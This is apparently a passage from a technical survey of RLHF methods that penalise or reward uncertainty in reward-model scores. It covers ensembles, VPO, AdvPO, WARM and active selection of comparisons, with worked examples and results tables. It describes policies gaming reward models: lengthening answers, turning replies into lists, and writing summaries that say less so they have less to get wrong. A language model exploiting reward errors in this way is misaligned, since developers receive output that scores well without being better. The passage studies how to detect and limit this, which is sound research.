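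Uncertainty alone justifies neither a penalty nor a bonus. The RLHF objective is linear in the reward, so a developer who trusted p and cared only about the average result would use the mean reward and choose B. A penalty makes sense if p itself may be wrong, and a bonus makes sense if the developer will learn something from trying B.

In the example, there is a lot to learn. The models' probabilities that B beats A are 0.88, 0.87, 0.75, 0.27 and 0.27. Suppose the five models are equally plausible and a labeler picks B. By Bayes' rule, the two doubters' combined weight drops from 40% to 18%. B's mean rises to 3.2 and its variance falls to 1.23, so even after the penalty it scores 2.6 and beats A. If the labeler picks A instead, the doubters' weight rises to 75% and B's mean falls to 1.6. One comparison is enough to decide which response the policy should favour. (In practice developers retrain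 reward models rather than reweight them, and one label usually changes the scores much less.)

### Scores without a shared zero point

The example assumed that the reward models share a zero point, but Bradley-Terry training doesn't ensure this. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the minimum and median of the models' scores are meaningless if the models have different zero points.

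Adding 5 to both of the fifth model's scores gives A 7 and B 6. A still leads by one point, and B's chance of winning under that model is still 27%. But the variance of A's scores rises from 0.004 to 4.0, while B's rises from 1.84 to 2.64. With λ = 0.5, A now gets 1.00 and B gets 2.28, so the penalty favours B even though no model's score gap between A and B has changed. The worst-case rule's choice doesn't change under this shift, but subtracting 5 from the first model's scores would have reversed it, since the lowest scores would then be −3 for A and −1 for B. Neither shift changes the five choice probabilities or their standard deviation of 0.28.

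Active selection has the same problem when it starts from the spread of single scores. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) gives each response an upper and a lower bound, set at some multiple of the standard deviation above and below its mean score. It calculates the highest plausible probability that B beats A from B's upper bound and A's lower bound, and the lowest from B's lower bound and A's upper bound. With bounds one standard deviation from the mean, the original scores give a range of 0.31 to 0.88, close to the models' actual range of 0.27 to 0.88. After the fifth model's shift, the calculated range widens to 0.05 to 0.99.

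Centring the scores repairs this. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small term to each reward model's training loss:

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)\big)^2$$

Shifting the fifth model's scores from 7 and 6 to 0.5 and −0.5 removes this penalty and keeps the one-point difference. Melikidze and colleagues use the same penalty term to stop the heads of their ensemble from diverging.

If each model's scores are centred only on the average for A and B, the two scores become equal and opposite, so both responses have the same variance (0.45 here) and receive the same penalty. To show that B is more uncertain than A, a developer needs a baseline outside the pair, such as each model's average score for a sample of ordinary responses to the same prompt. The fifth model's extra 5 points would also appear in that average, so subtracting the average removes them and restores the original example. The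 uncertainty of a single response is therefore uncertainty about how it compares with the baseline, and it changes if the baseline does.

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, looked for offsets in an ensemble of ten reward heads on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. On each of four test sets, the variance of the heads' raw scores for the preferred response averaged more than 4. The gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores also varied from head to head, which offsets alone can't explain. Some of the disagreement was therefore real, though the raw variances may still include offsets.

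### Why the sign depends on whether new labels will follow

Banerjee and Gopalan illustrate the case for caution with a choice among three responses. The first has the highest estimated reward but the lowest true reward, and its estimate has a wide margin of error. The other two have lower estimates with narrow margins. A policy optimized on the estimates alone moves towards the worst response, while one that also accounts for the margins moves towards the better two.

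With a fixed set of preference labels, the reward model's overestimates do more harm than its underestimates. Training pushes the policy toward responses the reward model overrates, and no new labels correct the error. When the reward model underrates a good response, the policy misses an improvement but gets no worse.

Collecting new labels reverses this. If the policy produces an overrated response and labelers see it, it loses comparisons and its score falls. An underrated response is now more likely to stay misjudged, because the policy rarely produces it and labelers rarely get to correct its score. A bonus for uncertainty makes such responses more likely to reach labelers. Theorists call penalizing uncertainty "pessimism" and rewarding it "optimism in the face of uncertainty."

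Banerjee and Gopalan also compare a cautious policy, which may move only a little towards uncertain responses, with one whose limit ignores uncertainty. They prove that the cautious policy is no more likely than the other to end up worse than the reference policy. The proof assumes that the errors are normally distributed and independent across responses. Independence is a strong assumption, because a single offset pushes all of a model's scores for a prompt in the same direction.

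### Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization

Confidence intervals are hard to construct for large neural networks. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) get around this in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO) by building optimism or pessimism into the way the reward function is fitted:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big\{ \ell(r, \mathcal{D}) - \text{sign}\cdot\alpha\, J^*(r) \Big\}, \qquad J^*(r) = \max_\pi \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \Big\}$$

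The first term, ℓ, is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons D. J*(r) is the value that the best possible policy would achieve if r were the true reward, and α sets its weight. The sign is +1 (optimistic) when the developer can collect new labels and −1 (pessimistic) when the data are fixed. Among reward functions that fit the labels about equally well, the optimistic version selects one with a high J*, and the pessimistic version selects one with a low J*. The extra term affects r mainly where there are few comparisons, because changing r where there are many would make the fit much worse. The method therefore doesn't require calculating a variance.

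Suppose the five models in the example all fit the labels equally well, the reference policy produces A and B equally often, and β = 1. The optimistic version uses the second model, and its policy produces B 87% of the time. The pessimistic version uses the fourth or fifth, and its policy produces B 27% of the time.

The offset problem returns here in a more extreme form. Adding a constant to every reward leaves ℓ unchanged but raises J*, so the optimistic version could make J* as large as it liked without learning anything. Cen and colleagues therefore allow only reward functions whose average is zero over responses from a fixed calibration policy, π_cal. This constraint also simplifies the method. For the best policy under r, the quantity r − β log(π/π_ref) is the same for every response to a prompt, so its average over π_cal equals J*, and r drops out of that average because its mean is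 zero. Training can then work on the policy directly, as DPO does:

$$\min_\pi \Big\{ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) + \text{sign}\cdot\alpha\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] \Big\}$$

When new labels will be collected, the added term makes the calibration responses less likely and pushes the policy towards less familiar ones. When the data is fixed, the term makes the calibration responses more likely. If the reference policy also serves as π_cal, this pessimistic version amounts to a second KL penalty.

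The theoretical guarantees assume that the true reward is linear in a known set of d features, that its coefficient vector has length at most C, and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Over T rounds of optimistic training, the policies' total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly as √T, so the average shortfall halves when the number of rounds quadruples. With N fixed comparisons, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/√N if the comparisons cover the features well enough. Both rates match those of standard methods with explicit confidence bounds. However, the bound for optimistic training includes the factor exp(2C + C/β), which is about 163,000 for C = 1 and β = 0.1, so it describes how the error shrinks but gives no useful estimate of how many labels a developer needs.

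Cen and colleagues' experiments support pessimism more clearly than optimism. They trained three language models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by pairing each correct answer with each wrong one. DPO's accuracy dropped considerably after 1,000 training steps, while pessimistic VPO maintained its accuracy. These labels were correct by construction, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with noisy human choices.

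In the first test of the optimistic version, a small PaLM 2 model learned to summarise Reddit posts while a larger one labelled its responses. The small model's win rate against its starting version fluctuated more than with online DPO but ended higher. A second test trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, for three rounds on another model's feedback and compared it with DPO results from an earlier paper. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives the percentage of answers that a judge model prefers to a baseline's, adjusted for length, and MT-Bench gives a mark out of ten.

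| Round | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, VPO | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, VPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20.53 | 22.53 | 7.53 | 7.50 |
| 2 | 22.12 | 21.84 | 7.55 | 7.62 |
| 3 | 22.19 | 22.15 | 7.46 | 7.61 |

VPO's two-point lead on AlpacaEval disappeared by the second round. Better exploration might well produce this pattern by speeding up early progress towards the same level. But one benchmark is weak evidence for that, and VPO had no early lead on MT-Bench.

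### Doubts about the theory

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that a bonus of this kind fails to produce optimism. They prove that, with the usual KL penalty, adding J* to the reward model's training leaves the resulting policies unchanged. However, their proof omits VPO's constraint on the average reward, and without it the bonus's only effect can be to raise every score by the same amount. With the constraint, and with the reference policy as π_cal, the bonus equals β times the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference, measured on the reference's own responses. This pushes the policy away from the reference, but it is less clear that it pushes the policy towards responses worth labelling. Li and colleagues treat a response as uncertain if earlier policies (in practice, the reference policy) rarely produce it, and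 a string of random characters would meet that criterion.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) poses a more basic challenge by analysing a method with neither a bonus nor a penalty. In each round, the method fits the preference model, trains the policy on the plain estimates, and requests a comparison between one response from that policy and one from the reference policy. The trained policy's total shortfall grows only as log T, a better rate than the √T that Cen and colleagues prove for VPO, though this total excludes the shortfall of the reference policy's responses. With fixed data, plain estimates also match the best known rate for pessimistic methods. In the paper's simulations, they performed about as well as the more elaborate methods.

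The KL penalty makes this possible. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy's probability for any response stays within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference's. The policy therefore keeps sampling every response that the reference can produce, which provides some exploration, and it can't move arbitrarily far from the reference, which provides some caution. Both effects weaken as β falls. At β = 1 the factor is 2.7, but at β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, and Wu and colleagues' bound on the total shortfall grows by a similar factor. Their result removes the theoretical need for an uncertainty bonus or penalty when the KL penalty is strong, but either one could still make a large practical difference when it is weak.

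## Penalising uncertain rewards: what it prevents and what it misses

An uncertainty penalty is most likely to help when the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization, or when a KL penalty strong enough to prevent it would limit how much the policy improves. Coste and colleagues were the first to test such penalties in RLHF for language models, and their results are among the most favourable.

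### Ensembles against a gold reward model

"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" fine-tuned five reward models on responses to the same 46,000 prompts and varied only the random seed, which sets the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training data. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and most of the reward models had 44 million. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences served as the gold reward model. The paper then optimised against the ensemble with best-of-n sampling, using up to 12,500 responses per prompt, or with 3,000 steps of PPO.

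With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles' final gold score was up to about 30% higher than that of a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The worst-case rule and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the plain mean overoptimized when the labels were noisy.

The 75% figure makes the gain look larger than it is. It is a percentage of a score whose zero point is arbitrary, and it compares results at 12,500 samples, after some of the single reward models had passed their peak. Prompt by prompt, the answer selected using the variance penalty had a higher gold score than the one selected using a single reward model 58.2% of the time. The figure for the plain mean was 57.8%, so nearly all of this advantage came from averaging five scores rather than from penalising disagreement.

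The penalty mattered more under PPO. The table gives win rates against a single reward model for two other reward-model sizes, all trained on noisy labels.

| Size of each reward model | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

This is probably because best-of-n can only choose among responses the original policy produces, while PPO can make a rare response common and then move on to stranger ones. When Coste and colleagues ran PPO on the mean score with noisy labels, the variance of the ensemble's scores grew about 2.5-fold during training. With the penalty, it grew by only about 20%.

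Even so, the penalty alone only reduced overoptimization under PPO. Stopping it also required a KL weight of 0.01, which caused no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, stopping it required a KL weight of 0.2, and the final policy was considerably worse. A single reward model produced its best policy with a KL weight of 0.01, despite some overoptimization. The policy trained with the penalised ensemble of 44-million-parameter models still beat that policy on 63.0% of prompts.

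The sample answers give some idea of what a higher gold score meant. Asked for the nearest airport to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model named the right one, then repeated several times that it was a major hub for a variety of airlines. The policy trained with the variance penalty named the same airport without the repetition, an obvious symptom of overoptimization, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is actually about 14 miles south.

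It is unclear how well these results carry over to human labels. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so the errors didn't favour any particular kind of response. What a reward model learns from such errors probably depends a good deal on its seed, so averaging across the ensemble can remove much of it. But people's mistakes are often systematic. If labelers tend to favour longer answers, for example, every member of the ensemble will learn to favour them too.

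### Human preferences and separate pretraining runs

Eisenstein and colleagues used comparisons made by people for two of their three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and continuing a helpful dialogue. They also tested whether ensembles work better when their members come from different pretraining runs, as Gleave and Irving had suspected. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. An ensemble could then combine five reward models from one pretraining run, or one from each of the five runs.

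The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. On summaries, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the models often differed on which of many responses scored highest. Given 16 summaries, two 3-billion-parameter models from the same pretraining run gave the same one the top score about 57% of the time, compared with only 40% for two from different runs.

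Comparing models from the same pretraining run also exposed less of their error. On average, a 3-billion-parameter model gave a score of 2.88 to the summary it rated highest out of 64. Other models from the same pretraining run gave that summary 2.63, and models from other runs gave it 2.35. If 2.35 is the best estimate, the first model overrated the summary by 0.53, but comparing it with models from its own run shows an overestimate of only 0.25. The real overestimate may be larger than 0.53, because all 25 models learned from the same comparisons.

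Eisenstein and colleagues trained a larger T5 reward model as an evaluator to measure the effect on responses. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which this evaluator scored the best-of-n response above one from the original policy. The penalised versions subtract one standard deviation from the mean score.

| 3-billion-parameter reward models | Summaries (n = 64) | Dialogue (n = 32) |
| --- | --- | --- |
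| One model | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, penalised | 87.2 | 78.8 |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Five pretraining seeds, penalised | 89.5 | 79.7 |

Both ensembles beat the single model, and the one with different pretraining seeds did better. But penalising disagreement lowered all of these scores. It helped slightly with the smallest reward models on summaries, where the pretraining ensemble's win rate rose from 72.1% to 73.1%. Eisenstein and colleagues always subtracted exactly one standard deviation, so a penalty with a tuned weight might have done better. Still, their results and those of Coste and colleagues suggest that the gains in best-of-n sampling come mostly from averaging.

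Under PPO, overoptimization returned in many runs, with the evaluator's score falling while the training objective kept improving. This was most common with single reward models, but it also happened in many cases with ensembles that shared a pretraining run. It was least common with the pretraining ensembles, where it occurred only at the smallest size. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimization when they instead prompted PaLM 2, a general-purpose model, to judge the responses. Unlike PaLM 2, their T5 evaluator had learned from the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it probably shared some of their errors.

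### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for particular habits that policies picked up while training against an ensemble of 770-million-parameter reward models with different pretraining seeds:

- In dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%. In the human comparisons, only about 8% of responses were lists, and lists were no more common among the preferred responses than among the rejected ones.
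- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest stretch of text shared with the original post also doubled. Labelers had preferred slightly longer summaries, but nothing close to this length.
- On the third task, the reward model checked whether a news summary was consistent with its article. Summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, since a summary that says little has little to get wrong.

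Policies trained on individual ensemble members developed the same habits, so averaging the members could not remove them. These runs used the plain mean. A penalty for disagreement might have reduced the lists somewhat, because only three of the five members produced policies that wrote as many lists as the policy trained on the ensemble. But a penalty works only if the reward models disagree about the bad responses.

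Reward models may share an error that penalising their disagreement leaves mostly in place, as Gao and colleagues' example about answer length illustrates, with numbers added here. Suppose that answers in the training data have between 50 and 150 words, and longer ones are better. Five reward models learn that each extra word adds 0.018, 0.019, 0.020, 0.021 or 0.022 points. Length actually stops helping at 150 words, but none of the comparisons include longer answers. For an answer of 550 words, the models therefore add between 7.2 and 8.8 undeserved points for the extra 400 words. The mean error is 8 points and the variance is 0.32, so a variance penalty with a weight of 0.5 subtracts only 0.16 points and leaves an error of 7.84. The worst-case rule leaves an error of 7.2.

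Cancelling the error would require a penalty weight of 25, which would also take 25 points off any good answer on which the models' scores had a variance of 1. Adding more reward models with similar slopes would not help either, because the 8-point error is common to all of them.

The models share the error because they are trained on the same comparisons, have similar architectures and, in most ensembles, have the same pretraining. Earlier work on neural networks found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues think policy training moves responses far from that data, and they expect epistemic neural networks and Monte Carlo dropout to have the same weakness.

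Measuring distance from the training data, as Zhang and colleagues do, doesn't require disagreement, but it works better for new features than for extreme values of familiar ones. In the earlier example with 99 training responses, all with features (1, 0), a new response with features (0, 1) had an uncertainty of b. A response with features (5, 0) would get only 0.5b, although it lies far outside the training data. With 9,999 training responses, this falls to 0.05b. The formula assumes that the reward is linear in the features, so with plenty of data at moderate lengths, it assigns low uncertainty to very long answers too.

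### Later penalty methods

Later work has tried to make the uncertainty estimate cheaper, the ensemble more diverse, or the penalty less blunt.

| Method | What it adds | Policy it trained | How it measured quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhai and colleagues | A diverse LoRA ensemble | 1.3 billion and 7 billion parameters | Gold reward models of 6 billion and 3 billion parameters |
| Zhang and colleagues | Last-layer uncertainty and one penalty for the whole policy | 7 billion parameters | 13-billion-parameter gold reward model; GPT-4 with human labelers |
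| Pan and colleagues | Smaller updates from uncertain rewards | None | Held-out ratings |

Zhai and colleagues start from a weakness in the KL penalty. In PPO, the penalty for a sampled response is β times the logarithm of its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. If the current policy gives a poor response a probability of 0.001 and the reference gives it 0.002, the logarithm is −0.69, so with β = 0.1 the penalty becomes a bonus of 0.07. If the reward model also overrates this response, nothing counteracts the error at that point. The KL penalty becomes positive only once the policy produces the response more often than the reference does. By then training is already moving towards the response, whereas an uncertainty penalty can apply from the start.

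Zhai and colleagues report that their penalty was key to reducing overoptimization on both summarisation and dialogue. The dialogue result is harder to trust because the gold reward model was smaller than the 7-billion-parameter reward model it was meant to check. They chose that gold model because it had more training data.

Zhang and colleagues object to penalising each response separately. Their method, adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), imagines an adversary who chooses the least favourable weights for the reward model's last layer, within a margin of error around the learned ones. The adversary must use the same weights for every response. If g is the difference between the average features of the policy's responses and those of a set of reference responses, the adversary's best choice lowers the policy's average advantage over the reference by

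$$b\,\sqrt{g^{\top} M_D^{-1}\, g}$$

AdvPO's penalty applies the earlier uncertainty formula to an average instead of a single response. Suppose half the policy's responses have features (0, 1), the other half have (0, −1), and the reference average is (0, 0). A penalty on individual responses would apply to all of them, but AdvPO applies none because weights that overrate one half must underrate the other half by the same amount. If the policy begins to favour one half, g grows and so does the penalty. The reference responses can come from people or from the original policy, and the penalty is zero when the policy's average features match theirs.

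In the test with a gold reward model, the gold score fell during ordinary PPO but stayed high with AdvPO, whose policy stayed close to its starting point. Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on human comparisons and judged the resulting policies with a combination of GPT-4 and human labelers, because GPT-4's judgments depended too much on the order of the responses. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were mostly ties. "Last-layer penalty" means subtracting each response's own last-layer uncertainty from its reward.

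| Comparison | Dialogue, win–loss | Summaries, win–loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last-layer penalty against PPO | 33.5–27.0 | 50–30 |
| Last-layer penalty against ensemble penalty | 39.5–31.0 | 64–26 |
| AdvPO against PPO | 31.0–20.0 | 75–18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference responses | 35.5–25.0 | 55–39 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5–30.5 | 74–17 |
| AdvPO against ensemble penalty | 43.0–30.5 | 77–20 |
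| AdvPO against LoRA ensemble penalty | 65.5–19.0 | 84–16 |

On summaries, much of AdvPO's lead over PPO came from its good-quality reference responses. The lead was 57 points, but it fell to 16 when PPO also used those responses. On dialogue, where the reference responses varied in quality, the lead hardly changed. So the uncertainty estimate does seem to help, though by less than the full 57 points on summaries.

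The ensemble penalty did surprisingly badly. AdvPO beat it and ordinary PPO by about the same margin, which suggests that the penalty didn't help. The ensemble used three 3-billion-parameter reward models, while PPO used a single 7-billion-parameter one, so weaker reward models may have cancelled out any benefit from the penalty. The LoRA ensemble did much worse still, even though Zhang and colleagues tried two versions, including the one by Zhai and colleagues, and reported the better result for each dataset. However, AdvPO was Zhang and colleagues' own method, so they had an interest in its success, and penalties are sensitive to tuning.

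Pan and colleagues designed their method for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and calculates each one's advantage, which is how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's mean. The advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the response. In their example, the prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. A helpful answer gets a reward of 8 and a bloated one gets 20, raising the mean of the four responses to 9. Training therefore discourages the helpful answer, whose advantage is −0.15, and encourages the bloated one, whose advantage is +1.66.

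Their remedy treats each reward as a true value plus noise, and uses the width of the prediction interval to estimate the noise variance, σᵢ². The advantage becomes

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2+\sigma_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma_{\text{signal}}}$$

where μ is the group's mean reward and σ²_signal is the variance of the group's rewards minus the average noise variance. The first factor is close to 1 for a reliable reward and close to 0 for a very noisy one.

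Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the bloated answer and 1 for the other three. The rewards have a variance of about 44 and the average noise variance is about 26, which leaves a signal variance of about 18. The bloated answer's advantage improves clearly, falling from 1.66 to 0.40. But the helpful answer's advantage goes from −0.15 to −0.22, so training discourages it slightly more. The helpful answer's advantage can't become positive at any noise level, because the formula subtracts a mean that includes the inflated reward.

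Pan and colleagues claim that their method reduces reward hacking (exploiting a reward model's errors), but they test only how well it predicts held-out ratings. They leave its effect on policy training to future work.

### Guards that need no uncertainty estimate

Last-layer uncertainty takes almost no compute to calculate, so its wins over PPO in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues come from a comparison at nearly equal compute. Ensembles need more compute, and developers could put the same resources into other defences. Neither Coste and colleagues nor Eisenstein and colleagues show an ensemble penalty beating those defences when both use equal resources.

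The alternative that takes the least compute is a stronger KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to convergence at several KL weights. The table shows their evaluator's average score on the dialogue task for policies trained with the 220-million-parameter reward models, where overoptimization was severe.

| Reward | KL weight 0.025 | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
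| One model | −0.35 | 1.03 | 1.43 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 0.04 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, penalised | 0.24 | 1.59 | 1.43 |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 1.22 | 1.75 | 1.51 |
| Five pretraining seeds, penalised | 0.64 | 1.70 | 1.34 |

Comparisons at a single weak KL setting exaggerate how much an ensemble adds. At the lowest KL weight, the ensembles do far better than the single model, but raising the weight to 0.1 brings the single model to 1.43, higher than any ensemble at 0.025. With the best KL weight for each, the penalised fine-tuning ensemble leads the single model by 0.16 and the plain mean by 0.09. The pretraining ensemble leads the single model by 0.32, but does better without the penalty.

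Early stopping ends training before quality declines. Coste and colleagues extended some PPO runs to 10,000 steps, with noisy labels and a KL weight of 0.01, and found that the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best. They conclude that ensembles remove the need for early stopping, but they did not compare the ensemble with a single reward model stopped at its peak.

Finding that peak requires human labels, though perhaps not many. With 400 comparisons, a developer can estimate a win rate to within about 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. Checking ten points in a training run would take 4,000 comparisons, about 6% of the number in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation dataset. Unlike early stopping, though, a better reward signal can raise the peak itself.

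Accuracy on held-out comparisons can't replace those checks. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, the reward model with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization, while some with lower losses did. This is one practical reason to use ensembles, because a developer who trains five reward models can't easily tell which of them is safe to use alone, and combining them avoids the choice.

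In 2024, Ramé and colleagues proposed weight-averaged reward models (WARM), which average the parameters of several fine-tuned reward models to make a single one. If the models differ only slightly, the merged model's score for a response is close to the mean of their scores. Training takes as much compute as it does for an ensemble, but scoring a response takes one model instead of five. The merged model gives no measure of disagreement, so it can't be used to penalise uncertain rewards. That may be a small loss, because the plain mean often matched or beat the penalised score in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. A greater drawback is that the models must share a pretraining run, because averaging the weights of separately pretrained networks generally doesn't produce a working one. WARM therefore can't use the more diverse ensembles that performed best.

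Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, try to keep the policy within the reward model's training data directly. Their reward model has a second output that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in the training responses. The method assigns the lowest possible value to any token that this output gives zero probability, and estimates the value of all other tokens by the usual rule. Language models almost never give a token a probability of exactly zero, so a practical version needs a cutoff. Dai and colleagues argue that KL and ensemble penalties also lower the value of ordinary responses, and that their method avoids this.

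To test the idea, Dai and colleagues compared responses from policy training with responses from the initial policy. The reward model agreed with a gold reward model on 75.9% of pairs when the responses contained only supported tokens, but on 58.1% when they contained unsupported ones. The rule therefore identifies a large group of unreliable scores without relying on disagreement between reward models. Dai and colleagues also report that their method prevented overoptimization better than the baselines. It would probably still miss some of the habits that the ensembles missed. For example, about 8% of the responses in the dialogue comparisons were lists, so a policy could turn every answer into a list without using an unsupported token.

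A larger reward model is perhaps the most natural alternative to an ensemble, because it can use the same amount of memory. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles still helped with larger reward models, so developers can combine the two. As they also argue, fine-tuning several copies of a model takes less compute than pretraining a larger one, but a developer who can download a larger pretrained model doesn't need to pretrain one.

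Eisenstein and colleagues' results can be used to compare several small reward models with one large one, though they don't make this comparison themselves. The table gives best-of-n win rates according to their evaluator, using the mean score for each ensemble.

| Reward models | Total parameters | Summaries | Dialogue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five of 220 million, fine-tuning seeds | 1.1 billion | 70.0 | 74.1 |
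| Five of 220 million, pretraining seeds | 1.1 billion | 72.1 | 75.2 |
| One of 770 million | 0.77 billion | 79.2 | 75.9 |
| Five of 770 million, fine-tuning seeds | 3.9 billion | 81.4 | 77.6 |
| Five of 770 million, pretraining seeds | 3.9 billion | 85.0 | 79.2 |
| One of 3 billion | 3 billion | 85.3 | 77.9 |

In all four comparisons, the larger single model beats the ensemble that shares a pretraining run, despite having fewer parameters in total, though some of the margins on dialogue are tiny. Ensembles of separately pretrained models do better. Five 770-million-parameter models nearly match the 3-billion-parameter model on summaries and beat it on dialogue. Subtracting the standard deviation lowers that dialogue result from 79.2 to 77.9, equal to the single model's. The evaluator may slightly favour the larger models because it is an even larger model from the same family.

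The results under PPO are much the same when each reward model or ensemble uses its best KL weight. An ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models with different fine-tuning seeds reached an evaluator score of 1.66 on summaries and 2.20 on dialogue, compared with 1.73 and 2.32 for the single 3-billion-parameter model. With different pretraining seeds, the ensemble scored 2.04 and 2.29, clearly ahead of the single model on summaries and about level on dialogue. A developer with a fixed amount of memory would therefore do better to start with the largest available reward model than with several smaller copies of one pretrained model, though an ensemble from separate pretraining runs can compete.

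## Choosing which comparisons to label

An uncertainty penalty keeps a policy away from responses that the reward model may have misjudged, but it doesn't correct the misjudgements. New labels can. A developer who is still collecting comparisons can use the same uncertainty estimates to choose them, in a loop:

1. Take a batch of prompts and have the policy generate several candidate responses to each.
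2. Score the candidates with the reward model, and calculate how much a label on each possible pair would be worth.
3. Send the most valuable pair for each prompt to labelers.
4. Update the reward model on the new labels and, in some systems, update the policy too.
5. Repeat with the next batch.

The usual practice, called passive exploration, is to sample two responses and have people compare them. Sampling more responses gives more pairs to choose from. Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Scoring every pair takes little compute when the ensemble shares a backbone, so most of the extra compute goes to generating the responses.

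### Rules for scoring a pair

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, compared several rules for the second step. One of them, infomax, chooses the pair for which the ensemble's predicted probabilities vary most:

$$(y,y') = \arg\max_{y_i,\,y_j}\; \mathrm{Var}_Z\Big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_i,Z)-r(x,y_j,Z)\big)\Big]$$

Here Z indexes the ensemble members. If every member predicts a 50% chance that one response is preferred over the other, the variance across members is zero, so infomax skips pairs whose only remaining uncertainty is label noise. It prioritizes pairs whose labels are likely to change the reward model, whether or not the change would help find a good response.

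Double Thompson sampling concentrates on candidates that might be the best. It draws a random member of the ensemble and takes the response which that member scores highest, then does the same with a second random member:

$$y = \arg\max_{y_i} r(x,y_i,Z), \qquad y' = \arg\max_{y_i} r(x,y_i,Z')$$

If both members rate the same response highest, the algorithm draws the second member again. After 30 failed attempts, it takes a random response instead.

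The two rules can disagree sharply. Suppose the policy in the earlier example generates responses A and B and also two poor ones, C and D:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| D | −4 | 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 |

All five models score C and D below A and B, but they differ on whether C or D is worse. The probability that C beats D is 0.98 under three models and 0.02 under the other two, a variance of 0.22. The variance for A and B is only 0.08, so infomax sends C and D to the labelers. Double Thompson sampling draws B 60% of the time and A 40%, so it almost always sends A and B. A label on C and D may improve the scores of similar responses to other prompts, but it won't help with the choice between A and B.

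A third approach comes from experimental design, the branch of statistics that plans which measurements to take. It doesn't need an ensemble. As explained earlier, one comparison contributes Fisher information p(1−p)ΔφΔφᵀ, where Δφ is the difference between the two responses' features. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, add up this information over all the comparisons labelled so far and use the total to measure how unfamiliar a new pair is:

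$$H = \lambda I + \sum_{s} p_s(1-p_s)\,\Delta\phi_s\,\Delta\phi_s^{\top}, \qquad b(x,y,y') = \sqrt{\Delta\phi^{\top} H^{-1}\,\Delta\phi}$$

Their method, APO, then picks the prompt and pair of responses with the largest b, which is the pair whose differences the existing labels cover least. This resembles the last-layer uncertainty that Zhang and colleagues used for penalties, but b is based on differences between responses, so politeness doesn't count as well covered when both responses in every labelled pair are polite. A new pair in which only one response is polite therefore gets a large b.

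The practical version of APO drops the factor p(1−p) to save computation. The labels then have no influence on b, so with fixed features a developer could choose every comparison before collecting any labels.

### Experiments from 2024

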